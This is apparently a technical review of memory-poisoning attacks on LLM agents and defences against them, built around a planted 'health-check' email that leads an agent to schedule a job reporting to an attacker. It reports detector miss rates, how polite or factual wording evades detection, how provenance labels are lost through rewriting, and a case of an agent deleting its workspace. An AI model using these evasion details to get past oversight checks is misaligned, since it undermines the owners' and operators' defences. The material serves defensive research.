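As in the earlier experiments, newer versions weren't consistently safer. GPT-5 sent mail to the attacker in 1 of 10 runs and GPT-5.1 in all 10.

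### Detectors that look for commands

Leong's attack used one main document, so it can't show which kinds of planted text are easiest to detect. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark with 3,240 attacks and 2,997 harmless examples. It divides the attacks by whether the text contains an explicit sign, such as a command to remember something.

An attack doesn't need such a command, because agents save text for other reasons. An agent may have standing instructions to keep anything relevant, summarise a long conversation when its context window fills up, or turn a completed task into a reusable skill. In the tests, OpenClaw saved the planted content in 34% of cases and Hermes, another open-source agent, in 67%. When the content was in memory, it influenced a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes, which loads its memory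 automatically at the start of each session. Both agents used the same language model, so the differences came from the software around it.

Dash and colleagues then tested four detectors designed for prompt injection, and retrained or adapted three of them for memory attacks.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless text flagged | Caught, with explicit signs | Caught, without explicit signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
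| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.7% | 5.3% | 48.3% | 46.7% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.0% | 8.7% | 72.8% | 43.3% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.6% | 2.7% | 74.5% | 42.3% |

Every detector was worse at finding attacks that lacked explicit signs. Dash and colleagues conclude that retraining doesn't meaningfully help, but the results vary. After retraining, PIGuard caught more than twice as many of these less obvious attacks, but it also flagged sixteen times as much harmless text.

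In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) show that an attack's wording can greatly affect whether it is detected. They wrote two versions of the same attacks on an office assistant, one that gave direct instructions and one that made polite requests or described false facts. ChatGPT, prompted to look for injections, detected 85% of the first version and 6% of the second. DataFilter detected neither version.

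Tests with obvious commands can therefore make a detector look much better than it is. In *MEMSAD* (2026), a language model caught every planted entry, which the paper attributes to command-style wording that is easy to match. The health-check tip has no such wording. A detector that looks for instructions would have even more trouble with a false statement, which may contain none.

### Split and dormant attacks

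A filter that checks each memory before the agent saves it also has to judge text without knowing how the agent will use it. Gao and colleagues measured the effect with ten models. They compared the split attacks described earlier, which need several records, with direct and dormant attacks, which need only one. Direct attacks are openly harmful, while dormant attacks matter only in a particular situation, such as when the user asks for a monthly report.

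The table shows how often the agent's answer matched what the attacker wanted.

| Defence | Direct | Split | Dormant | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Lower ranking for less trusted sources, at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Check for conflicts with trusted memories, at writing | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
| Filter for unusual content, at writing | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% | 43.4% |
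| The three above combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |
| Prompt Guard, at writing | 12.6% | 30.4% | 35.1% | 27.7% |
| Language model as judge, at writing | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |

The conflict check stopped most direct attacks but missed more than a fifth of split and dormant ones. Gao and colleagues describe both as structural blind spots in write-time defences. The structural problem is clearest for split attacks, because the filter must accept or reject the first record before the others exist.

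The case is weaker for dormant attacks, because they also succeeded more often without a defence. The judge cut the success rate of direct attacks from 45.4% to 12.1%, a 73% reduction, and that of dormant attacks from 76.7% to 19.2%, a 75% reduction. A dormant record can contain both the condition and the harmful instruction, so a judge may be able to flag the record without predicting when the condition will occur.

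The system loaded only three records for each request, so a split attack could fail if one of its pieces wasn't among them. This may be why ranking less trusted sources lower worked so well against split attacks, although it hardly affected direct ones. When all the pieces loaded together, they changed the answer in the attacker's favour 83.6% of the time.

### What the filters block by mistake

A filter can keep the attack success rate low by letting the agent save very little. Gao and colleagues included a control that rejected every new memory. Only 3.7% of attacks succeeded against this control, a lower rate than for any real defence, but the agent correctly answered only 2.2% of questions that depended on legitimate new information.

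Accuracy on harmless tasks stayed near 94% with the real defences, so they seem to do little damage by comparison. But those tasks relied on background memories, which the conflict check and the unusual-content filter admitted automatically, so accuracy would have stayed high even if these two filters had rejected every useful update. Gao and colleagues also set the adjustable thresholds to keep about 85% of harmless memories, which implies losing about 15%.

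Torres and colleagues tested the trade-off on an assistant that has to remember changes such as new deadlines and contact details. Without a defence, an average of 98% of their planted messages entered memory, and the attack activated about 60% of the time. Their defence, AM-Sentry, combines a policy for saving memories with a second check when the agent retrieves them.

In the strictest version of the policy, a language model gives each proposed memory seven scores from 0 to 1, with higher scores for safer or more useful content. The first, s₁, measures harmlessness. The others cover sensitive data (s₂), trust in the source (s₃), agreement with other memories (s₄), whether the text informs or instructs (s₅), whether someone can verify it (s₆) and its likely future use (s₇). The software then calculates

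F = 0.6 × (s₂ + s₃)/2 + 0.4 × (s₄ + s₅ + s₆ + s₇)/4

It rejects the memory if s₁ is below 0.6 or F is below 0.4. If the memory passes, a second model checks for signs that the text manipulated the first model.

The health-check tip might well pass the second threshold. If it scores 0 for its unknown sender and for verifiability, but 1 for everything else in the formula, then F = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.6. Unless the second model flagged it, the decision would depend on whether the first model identified a friendly tip with a link as potentially harmful.

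The strictest policy let in an average of 15% of the planted messages with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 77% with the small Llama 3.1 8B. After Torres and colleagues added the retrieval check, the average rate of complete attacks fell below 12% for the larger models and to 20% for Llama.

The filter had little measured effect on the agent's performance. With one of the five memory systems, a score for how closely answers matched the correct ones fell by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale of 0 to 1 for the affected models, and tool use was about as accurate as before. Llama was an exception because it rejected useful memories along with harmful ones. However, the test covered a simulated working week, and a wrongly rejected memory might not matter until months later. The attackers also didn't know about the defence, so they couldn't adapt to it.

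### One planted item in 100,000

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose one in every 100,000 items that an agent saves is an attack, and a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless items. Then 100,000 items produce on average

- 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 true alarms, and
- 99,999 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 false alarms.

That is about 1,050 false alarms for each attack caught, so the probability that any particular alarm is real is about 0.1%.

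The rates that Dash and colleagues measured lead to similar or worse ratios at the same frequency of attacks.

| Detector | False alarms per 100,000 items | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| PIGuard | 330 | 860 |
| PromptArmor | 1,000 | 1,480 |
| PIGuard, retrained | 5,330 | 11,200 |
| CommandSans | 45,000 | 86,000 |

PIGuard raises the fewest false alarms per attack caught even though it misses most attacks, because when attacks are this rare, the false positive rate matters far more than the detection rate. To get down to one false alarm per attack caught, the detector in the example could flag only about 1 in 105,000 harmless items. Confirming a rate that low would take a test with roughly 300,000 harmless items and no false alarms. Leong's frontier judges made no mistakes on harmless documents, but 50 trials can't rule out an error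 rate of several percent.

The frequency of one in 100,000 is invented because nobody knows the real figure, which may be much higher for an agent that reads a public inbox than for one that reads only internal files.

A poor ratio may also be tolerable for a small organisation. If its agents save 500 external items a day, a 1% false positive rate means about five false alarms a day, which someone could check in ten minutes. Staying attentive would be harder, because real attacks would come about 200 days apart. At the same rate, a service that saved ten million items a day would get 100,000 false alarms, and if it blocked flagged items automatically, its users would lose that many legitimate memories each day.

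Checking items later, when an agent loads them before a consequential action, can improve the ratio of true to false alarms. Suppose the agent loads only 1,000 of the 100,000 items before an action such as creating a scheduled job, and the planted item is one of them. The same detector would then raise about 10 false alarms instead of 1,000. An action gate could run this check.

Checking memories at every retrieval can remove harmless content more often than checking messages before anything is saved. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) reports tests of defences on conversations that contained no attacks. A language model that checked each message before the agent saved anything from it blocked 0.4% of 2,250 messages. The same model, with a different prompt, dropped 2.2% of the memories it checked at retrieval. Each question retrieved ten memories, so 14.9% of questions lost at least one.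 A reviewer examined 50 of the dropped memories and found a good reason to drop only two.

Bhowmik suggests two possible reasons for the difference. The retrieval check saw a short extract without the message it came from, and it judged the same memory again each time a question brought it up. Neither check measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the study couldn't rule out a loss of two or three percentage points. The checks added 1.5% to the agent's token use at writing and 3.0% at retrieval.

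### Scanning the store again

An operator can inspect text when it arrives and scan the agent's memory again whenever a better detector becomes available, as long as the planted text hasn't yet taken effect. Leong's results suggest that an operator who used the 7-billion-parameter judge in the spring would have missed the planted policy document, but could have found it later by running a frontier model on the same collection.

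Running the same detector again adds much less. In Bhowmik's tests, the check at write time blocked the same three messages in each of three runs. Rescanning helps when there is a new model, new information about attacks, or other records that have arrived since the first scan. Having the later records could expose attacks split across several records, because the scan can examine all the pieces together. It couldn't compare every pair, since 100,000 records form about five billion pairs, but it could test the groups of records that the system tends to load together.

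The scan also has to happen before the trigger. If the operator scans every P days and the dwell time is D days, the chance that a scan falls between planting and trigger is

min(1, D/P)

With monthly scans and a dwell time of one week, the chance that a scan falls within the dwell time is 7/30, or about 23%. Daily scans would always fall within that week, but they might all use the same detector.

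Frequent scans can take a lot of time. According to *MEMSAD*, a language model takes about 1.2 seconds to check one entry, so checking 100,000 entries one at a time would take 33 hours. The paper's own detector, which looks for statistical anomalies, takes less than a millisecond per entry. *MEMSAD* proposes using the fast detector first and sending only borderline entries to the language model. A full rescan with a 1% false positive rate would also raise another 1,000 false alarms, unless the operator kept a record of entries that a person had already cleared.

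In February 2026 OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, would check all skills published on ClawHub, OpenClaw's skill marketplace. ClawHub blocks skills that the scan finds malicious and rescans active ones daily in case a clean skill later becomes harmful, according to The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026). OpenClaw's maintainers warned that a well-hidden prompt injection could still get through. The scans don't cover the notes that an agent writes on its owner's computer.

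Notes are harder to rescan because they change. Yang and colleagues had to look for planted text in three forms: the exact words, a paraphrase, and a fragment. Their judge knew what the attacker had written, which an operator usually wouldn't. Operators could avoid some of this difficulty by keeping the original emails and web pages, so that a new detector could scan the attacker's own words.

Even unaltered text can be hard to recognise as an attack. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) argues that dormant instructions look like normal content until something activates them, so they easily get past a language model that audits the memory afterwards. It proposes weakly activating memories to expose the harmful ones, a method closer to Steinhauser and Tůma's substitution test than to a scan.

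Another option that doesn't require a better detector is to trust every memory less as it ages. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) describes a system that gives each entry a trust score, lowers it over time and stops using the entry when the score falls below a threshold. This limits how long a poisoned entry stays in use, but a customer's delivery address or long-standing preference would expire as well.

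None of these studies rescans a store with a better detector and counts how many planted items the second scan finds before they are triggered. *memorywire* (2026) describes the closest test, PurgeBench, which plants 30 harmful entries in a memory store and compares seven ways of cleaning it. Methods score higher for removing harmful entries, keeping useful ones and preventing the harmful ones from coming back. A method that does nothing or deletes everything scores zero.

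Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. *memorywire* concludes that recovery depends on records of origin and the ability to restore earlier versions, not on detecting unusual content. All the automatic methods that didn't wipe the store failed when a harmful instruction was part of a useful memory from a trusted source, because deleting the instruction would also have deleted the useful fact. The software sets those entries aside for a person to review.

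## Experiments and proofs on tracking where stored content came from

A system can delete untrusted memories, or block actions based on them, only if it knows where each memory came from. The designs published since May 2026 for tracking this in agents mostly follow RESIN, the web system that stored a policy with each piece of data. They label text when it arrives, give anything derived from that text the labels of its inputs, and check those labels before a consequential action.

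The second step is the hard one for an agent, because a summary can lose any sign of its source. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent without source labels that reads a web page recommending a procedure, summarises it, and saves a note presenting the procedure as the user's own habit. In one test with a small model, 99% of malicious cases produced a note that gave outside content this false authority, although only 8% led to the harmful action. The other notes may still be dangerous, because they give the agent no reason to distrust them in a later session.

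### The health check at a provenance gate

Maloyan and Namiot give each incoming item a label made up of a channel, a person and a device. The owner decides which people and devices to trust. For an item b, τ(b) is the set of labels it received on arrival, and Π(b) is the set it inherited from whatever contributed to it. If a process f produces something new from the items b₁ to bₙ, the result inherits

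Π(f(b₁, …, bₙ)) = ⋃ᵢ (τ(bᵢ) ∪ Π(bᵢ))

A derived item carries the union of its sources' labels, so rewriting can add labels but never remove them. The text of a tool call is also a derived item, so the model can't remove an address's labels by retyping it.

Before a consequential action α, the gate takes everything that has been in the model's context since the session began, adds the action's arguments, and combines all their labels into one set, Π_α. With T as the set of trusted labels, the action may run only if

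Π_α ⊆ T, or the owner has approved this exact action.

The gate also blocks any action that has an unknown type or an unlabelled input. The labels in the health-check example are as follows.

| Item | Labels it carries |
|---|---|
| The attacker's email | The email channel and the attacker |
| The agent's note | The same, inherited from the email |
| The owner's request | The owner, on the owner's device |
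| The scheduled job | Both the attacker's and the owner's |

The attacker's label isn't in T, so the gate blocks the job even though the owner asked for it.

The owner can still approve the job through a separate device that the model can't write to. The approval applies to a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the action's type, inputs, arguments, destination and device. Changing the web address would change the fingerprint and invalidate the approval. Each approval expires and works only once. The approval device should show the owner the full action, including the unfamiliar address, but an owner who approves it without reading it will still set up the attacker's job.

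### What the soundness theorem assumes

Maloyan and Namiot prove that every action their gate allows either has only trusted inputs or has a valid approval for that exact action. The proof rests on seven assumptions:

- every read and write of a stored item passes through one of ten checkpoints,
- arrival labels come from an authenticated source, and the model can't edit them,
- the software can list everything that may have influenced an action, and blocks the action if it can't,
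- approvals arrive through a channel the model can't write to,
- nobody can forge the approver's signature,
- no approval works twice, even if several actions run at once, and
- no two actions have the same fingerprint.

The last four requirements are familiar in cryptography and security engineering. The first is harder to meet in an agent that can run arbitrary programs, because a program might write a file or contact a server without passing a checkpoint. The design therefore also needs a sandbox around such programs.

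The published code implements five of the ten checkpoints, enough to cover the scheduler. In its tests, the gate blocks the health-check job and allows a job that comes entirely from the owner. Maloyan and Namiot didn't measure attack success rates for the gate and don't know how often it would interrupt legitimate work, leaving both questions to a later study.

They did run a small test of the alternative, warning the model and letting it decide. They gave one model the stored note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's standard warning about untrusted content. The model created a job with the attacker's address in 19 of 20 runs.

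### FIDES and CaMeL

Two designs from 2025, FIDES and CaMeL, had already put enforcement outside the model. *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) summarises both. CaMeL plans the task in isolation from untrusted data and gives individual values permissions that limit what the agent may do with them. FIDES labels data, hides selected tool results from the planning model, and allows restricted inspection of the hidden results.

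Both protect the path from a prompt to an action within one session. Unless the memory system also saves the labels, the health-check note would look like the agent's own clean memory when it is retrieved days later.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, tested a stand-in for FIDES and CaMeL that assumed stored memory was clean. Direct attacks succeeded 84% of the time and attacks that disguised their origin 68%, the same rates as with no defence. Louck did not test the actual software, and the result follows from the assumption about memory. It still shows that a single-session defence offers little protection against an attack that arrives through memory.

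### Binding authority to origin

Louck's own defence sets a memory's permissions when the agent saves it. Only memories from the user or a trusted tool may authorise actions. A summary of an untrusted page is also untrusted, as is the output of a trusted tool that received untrusted input.

This gate makes a narrower check than the one Maloyan and Namiot propose. It checks whether the value that matters for security, such as a payee or a web address, came from untrusted memory. If it did, the action needs either confirmation from two independent trusted sources or a fresh approval from the user. An attacker can't meet the first condition by planting the same claim on ten websites. In the health check, no trusted source would confirm the address, so the job would need the owner's approval.

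Louck reproduced four published attacks and ran them on eight models from six companies.

| Attack | What the attacker plants | No defence | Language model as detector | Tracking of derivations | Origin binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemMorph | Records disguised as technical facts | 27% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| MemoryGraft | False accounts of past successes | 41% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Trojan Hippo | A dormant instruction to send data out | 78% | 44% | 78% | 0% |
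| Conversational Trojan | A trigger set up through ordinary dialogue | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | | 38.2% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 0.0% |

None of the 1,152 attacks succeeded against origin binding. The agents completed 264 of 384 harmless tasks both with and without the defence.

The test software labelled every memory correctly and the gate applies a fixed rule to those labels, so an attack could have succeeded only through a gap in the rule or a bug. This makes it less surprising that none did. The experiment still provides evidence that the rule covers attacks designed by other people and that it didn't block the harmless tasks.

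Delay made no difference either when Louck put up to eight sessions between planting and trigger. Attacks succeeded 51–61% of the time on undefended agents and never on defended ones. A label doesn't weaken with age, so eighty sessions should give the same result if the memory system keeps the label. The labels also survived in a separate test with Mem0, which rewrites memories as it stores them. The attack success rate fell from 50% to zero in 96 runs, and the agents carried out 95 of 96 legitimate actions.

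A program also checked a formal proof by going through all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and up to two sessions. Extending the proof to larger systems relies partly on an argument worked out by hand.

The claim of equal usefulness depends partly on a rule that lets trusted sources confirm an outside value. When Louck removed the rule in one set of tests, the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 96% to 77%. When a legitimate value had no such confirmation, the gate always required the user to approve the action, and the headline figures don't count that as a loss. The rule also depends on the trusted sources staying honest. An attacker who controlled two independent ones succeeded 67% of the time, although requiring confirmation from a third brought the rate back to zero.

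### False memories that only change an answer

Like other action gates, origin binding doesn't stop a false memory from biasing an answer. Louck found that biased answers remained common under every defence.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured how much damage such memories can do, using 120 questions about a user's long conversation history. For each question, the attacker added three short exchanges that asserted a wrong answer, for example that the user had 15 playlists instead of 20. These exchanges contained no instructions and made up only 1.2% of the memory, but the agent's accuracy fell from 0.850 to 0.300. A content filter that had caught 83% of indirect injections in another test rejected none of the 360 exchanges, which were ordinary apart from being false.

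The memory system also had a defence based on provenance. When choosing which memories to load, it added a score for trust to a score for similarity to the question. With weights w_t for trust and w_s for similarity, and a gap of 0.7 between the trust scores of ordinary and untrusted memories, an untrusted memory ranks higher only if its lead in similarity is greater than

0.7 × w_t / w_s

At the default weights of 0.15 and 0.60, the required lead was 0.175. The false memories had a lead of 0.32 because their wording resembled the questions, so the defence had almost no effect. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 and 0.45, which raised the required lead to 0.544.

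| Content with an untrusted label | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, default penalty | Accuracy, stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The false memories only | 0.300 | 0.317 | 0.475 |
| The false memories and some harmless, irrelevant ones | 0.3167 | Not tested | 0.7000 |
| The genuine evidence, with no attack | 0.8583 | Not tested | 0.0417 |

The last row is the most worrying. When the true answers came through an untrusted channel, the stronger penalty kept all of them out of the model's context, and the agent got 5 of 120 questions right. It usually said it didn't know, which is better than a false answer, but a company that labelled a useful source too cautiously would effectively delete it.

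Karunanidhi concludes that no setting of the weights is usable. This is partly an extrapolation, because the experiments tried only two settings besides turning the penalty off, but the formula supports it. The required lead must be above 0.32 to keep out an attacker with a lead of 0.32, and genuine untrusted evidence must then meet the same requirement even though it wasn't written to match the question.

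The proposed alternative, which nobody has tested on this system, is to limit how many of the loaded memories can be untrusted. The limit would have to be quite strict, because only three of the 15 memories loaded per question were false, and a limit of three would have let them all in.

An action gate still lets the agent read untrusted memories, so it avoids the drop to 0.0417 but can't prevent the drop to 0.300. Showing the user where an answer came from might help with the second drop, if the user is likely to notice that a web page is an odd source for how many playlists they have.

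### What enforcement costs when nobody is attacking

Honest suppliers also send their bank details by email. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) measured how much trouble a provenance gate causes in such cases. Six models worked as a back-office assistant over 60 simulated sessions, handling payments and reports for invented companies. The user stated 20 details directly, 15 legitimate details came only from outside documents, and the attacker planted 30 items. Five versions of the workload gave 150 planted items per model.

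The experiment compared an undefended agent, an agent that could see provenance labels, and an agent whose software also enforced them. The first table shows the share of planted items that later caused a wrong action. With enforcement, the simulated user approved one in ten of the malicious values that reached a confirmation prompt.

| Model | No defence | Labels visible | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
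| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% |

Visible labels were nearly enough for four models. When only untrusted memories were available for an action, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never used them in 566 cases, while Llama used them in 347 of 349. Xu and colleagues had similar trouble with two small open models. In their synthetic tests, attack success was still 97% and 100% after they added readable notes about sources to the memories, but it fell to zero when they added a gate. An operator who relies on labels alone would have to test them again whenever the model changes.

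The second table comes from runs without an attacker. It shows the share of requests that the agent completed correctly without involving the user.

| Model | No defence | Labels visible | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 100% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 95% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 70% | 86% |
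| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89% | 75% | 86% |

All six models reached 86% with enforcement because each of the test's 15 legitimate outside details required one exchange with the user the first time an action depended on it. Those exchanges affected 15 of the 105 relevant requests, or 14%. After each exchange, the software stored the detail as the user's own statement. The number of exchanges therefore grows with the number of outside facts an agent relies on, and a busy agent with a stable list of suppliers might rarely need to ask.

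Four of the models did worse when the labels were visible but not enforced. If the user confirmed a supplier's account number, for example, the memory system without enforcement would later merge that answer with the supplier's original email, mark the combined note untrusted and let it expire after 20 sessions. The model would then ask the same question again. Of Gemini's 155 exchanges with the user, 80 concerned a detail the user had already supplied. The enforced version never merged trusted and untrusted entries.

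Bhowmik points out that the provenance check in *The Price of Safety* never blocked anything, because the conversations had no record of origin and the software treated every message as the user's. The study's apparently much lower overhead, with no extra tokens and no detectable loss of accuracy, is therefore not evidence about a check that has to handle untrusted content.

Xu and colleagues report that every harmless action that came with a recorded confirmation went ahead in their main tests, but this figure leaves out the effort of getting the confirmation. They also tested faulty records. With 20% of the provenance records missing, no attacks succeeded, but the success rate for harmless actions fell to 81%. Forging 10% of the confirmations let 8.8% of attacks through.

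### How many approvals, and how careful

The designs differ in how long an approval lasts. Suppose an agent pays 15 suppliers every month, using account numbers that originally came by email. Under Maloyan and Namiot's rule, each payment needs its own approval, so the owner gives 180 approvals a year. If the software saves each approved account number, as in the system Motwani tested, the owner gives 15 approvals in total.

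However, remembering approvals makes a mistaken approval more harmful. If one of the 15 numbers belongs to an attacker, the agent can pay the attacker every month without asking again. Jiang and colleagues limit this by tying each approval to an exact value and a particular tool, but the approval doesn't specify the purpose, so the agent could reuse the value with that tool for a different task.

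People may also stop reading the prompts. Attacks on Llama succeeded 4.7% of the time when Motwani's simulated user approved one in ten malicious values, and 15.3% of the time when it approved half. The rate stayed at zero for Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku because these models didn't propose untrusted values, so they never triggered the prompt. Because the user was simulated, these results don't show how often a tired employee would approve a bad account number.

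Jiang and colleagues suggest letting people use an item without confirming it themselves once enough other users have confirmed it. In a simulated community of 120 people, this saved each user an average of 2.36 approvals, or 38%. The method would suit common knowledge, such as how to fix a phone connection, better than one company's supplier accounts. It also relies on reviewers making different mistakes, because shared errors make a malicious item more likely to get through.

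### One web page, many untrusted notes

Motwani's software stored the user's statements separately. A rule that combines every label in the context can make an agent lose track of which information came from the user. Suppose the user asks the agent to look up a restaurant's opening hours and then mentions that their sister's birthday is on 9 May. When the agent saves a note about the birthday, the restaurant's page is still in the context, so the note inherits the page's label.

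A month later, the owner asks for a birthday reminder. The agent loads the note, and the gate blocks the reminder until the owner approves it. Anything else the agent saves in that session inherits the restaurant's label, even though the page is gone.

This can take over a whole memory store. In the earlier example, where 10% of stored items were untrusted and each session loaded eight, about 57% of new notes became untrusted. Even if that share stayed constant until the store had doubled in size, a third of all items would then be untrusted. The share of sessions that load at least one would be

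1 − 0.665⁸ ≈ 96%

At that point, the gate would require approval before almost every consequential action, and the owner would have little reason to read the requests.

Real sessions don't load memories at random, so the spread could be slower or faster than this. It would be faster for an agent that reads the web in every session.

### Ways to limit the spread

Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, pass on a label only if the source had enough influence on the new note. Trust levels run from 0 for trusted to 3 for outside content. For a new note c and each item p that was in the context, an attribution method estimates a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1. The note then takes the highest, and therefore least trusted, level among the items with

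w(p, c) > τ

where τ is now a threshold that the operator chooses. With a threshold of 0.3, a restaurant page with a weight of 0.05 wouldn't affect the birthday note, while an email with a weight of 0.9 would mark the health-check note as untrusted.

The label can disappear if the agent rewrites a note repeatedly. Ouyang and Hou model a case in which the weight starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each step, giving 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With the same threshold, the label remains for four steps and disappears at the fifth. The note then counts as trusted, which is the default when no source exceeds the threshold. An attacker might also remove the label sooner by influencing the language model that estimates the weights.

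In a version of this approach that Louck tested, attacks that used the agent's own summary succeeded 78% of the time. Treating unclear cases as untrusted stopped those attacks but also blocked every legitimate action with unclear origins. Ouyang and Hou's system stopped all three kinds of attack in their main results, but those results come from scripted agents and scripted weights, so they don't show how accurate the estimates would be in practice.

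Xu and colleagues instead trace each claim separately. Each part of a memory that affects an action gets the authority of its least trusted supporting source. The birthday would trace back to the owner's message, and the restaurant page wouldn't affect its authority. This requires a clear link between the memory and the tool call's arguments. If several memories match, the system keeps them all and uses the lowest trust level among them.

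Jiang and colleagues prevent the mixing altogether. The model that plans and uses tools receives a placeholder instead of each untrusted memory, while a separate model without tools searches the actual text. To use the content, the planning model has to send the exact text to a gate, where a person or another model confirms it. The restaurant page couldn't mark the birthday note because the planning model wouldn't have read the page without that confirmation.

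The proof, which a computer has checked for the single-user case, shows roughly that hidden text can affect the agent only by changing what the gate displays or what the reviewer decides. In tests with four models, no attack succeeded when the agent's own model did the confirming. However, the combined score for seven useful memory abilities was lower with this setup, at 79–90 out of 100 depending on the model, compared with 86–96 for a reviewer who always decided correctly.

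| Approach | What happens to the birthday note | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Combine all labels | It becomes untrusted | The label spreads to unrelated notes |
| Estimate influence | It stays trusted if the page's weight is low | A wrong estimate can lose a label that matters |
| Trace each claim | The date traces back to the owner | Some influences don't link to a particular argument |
| Hide untrusted text | The page never reaches the planning model | The agent can't use outside text until someone confirms it |

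Hiding the text looks like the strongest option for an agent with powerful tools, since it doesn't depend on guessing what influenced what. Tracing claims should be enough for an agent that mostly handles account numbers and addresses. Estimating influence is harder to recommend as the only safeguard, because it makes the defence depend on a model's judgement again. None of these studies compares the released systems directly, so this ranking could change.

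### How much of taint tracking survives a paraphrase

The parts of web taint tracking that don't depend on a message's wording carry over well to AI agents. An agent's software can record where a message came from before the model reads it, store that record where the model can't access it, and check it three weeks later. As with RESIN, the check works the same regardless of the caller or the delay.

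Precise tracking carries over only for values that have to stay intact, such as web addresses, account numbers and email addresses. In the health check, software can match the web address in the job to the one in the email. Louck warns that an attacker could disguise such a value, or get the model to assemble it from fragments in different memories.

Removing a label is also much harder than it was in RESIN, where escaping a comment was enough to get it past the check. No function can make a sentence safe for a language model to read, so the label has to stay until a person or some other trusted source confirms the content. A provenance gate therefore takes up the owner's time as well, whereas RESIN mainly added processor time.

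Tracking is hardest when the attacker's text influences a decision but doesn't appear in the action. Suppose a planted review persuades an agent to pay one of the owner's regular suppliers for an order that should have gone to another. The account number came from the owner, so a gate that traces only that number would allow the payment. A gate that combines every label in the context would block the payment, but it would also block harmless actions such as a birthday reminder.

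## Tracing a harmful action back to its source and cleaning the store

Some stored injections will get past even a provenance gate. Someone then has to work out what happened, perhaps weeks after the text arrived, and remove whatever the attacker left behind. Both jobs depend on records the system made before anyone suspected an attack.

### What the system has to record

An investigator needs four kinds of record.

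| Record | What it should hold | In the health check |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | The item, its source and the time | The email and its sender |
| Derivation | Everything in the context when the agent wrote a note | The note, linked to the session that read the email |
| Loading | Which stored items entered each session, and in which version | The note, in the session where the owner asked for the job |
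| Action | The full arguments and the result | The job and the address that receives its reports |

The records also have to refer to one another unambiguously. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings*, had agents in a simulated bank cite their inputs by short labels, then asked two language models to reconstruct 64 actions from the logs. In 28 cases, the models couldn't establish the cited source without a table linking labels to records. Without the table, Claude Sonnet named a source in 26 of those cases despite lacking adequate evidence. Twenty-two of those answers were right, but an investigator who had only the answers couldn't have told which.

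The agent shouldn't be able to edit these records. *memorywire* describes a memory log whose software only adds entries, but anyone who can write to the database file can delete rows. An agent that can run shell commands on the same computer might have that access, so the log is safer on a separate machine.

### From the job to the email, and back again

Suppose the owner notices that a scheduled job is sending reports to an unfamiliar address. With all four kinds of record, the investigator can work backwards:

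1. The action record gives the session that created the job and the address in its arguments.
2. The loading record lists eight stored items for that session. One of them, the note about the health check, contains the address.
3. The derivation record shows that the agent wrote the note in an earlier session, with the attacker's email in its context.
4. The arrival record gives the email's sender and date.

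The investigator then works forwards from the email. The agent may have saved other notes in the session where it read the email, and in later sessions it may have loaded those notes, written new ones or taken actions. As with spreading labels, this search lists everything the email could have influenced, so it may include notes the email didn't affect. The investigator can start by searching the list for the address and the sender's name, then read the rest.

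*Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that does this kind of tracing for OpenClaw. It represents inputs, memories, decisions and tool calls as a graph, and follows the links in both directions from a suspicious point. In one test, an attacker disguised a destructive command as a maintenance rule and got it into the agent's memory. The agent ran the command in a later session and deleted its own workspace. The tool traced the deletion to the memory, and the memory to the original input. For this to work, the researchers had to add code to OpenClaw that recorded how it assembled each prompt. They evaluated the tool on four attacks that they staged themselves, so the results don't show how often the tracing would fail or wrongly identify a harmless memory as the source.

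### How long to keep the records

Let D be the dwell time and L the delay between the harmful action and the investigation. The system has to keep the arrival record for at least

D + L

If the owner asks for the health check 35 days after the email arrives and notices the problem two weeks later, the record must last 49 days. OpenClaw's audit log keeps entries for only 30 days, so the record would be gone by then.

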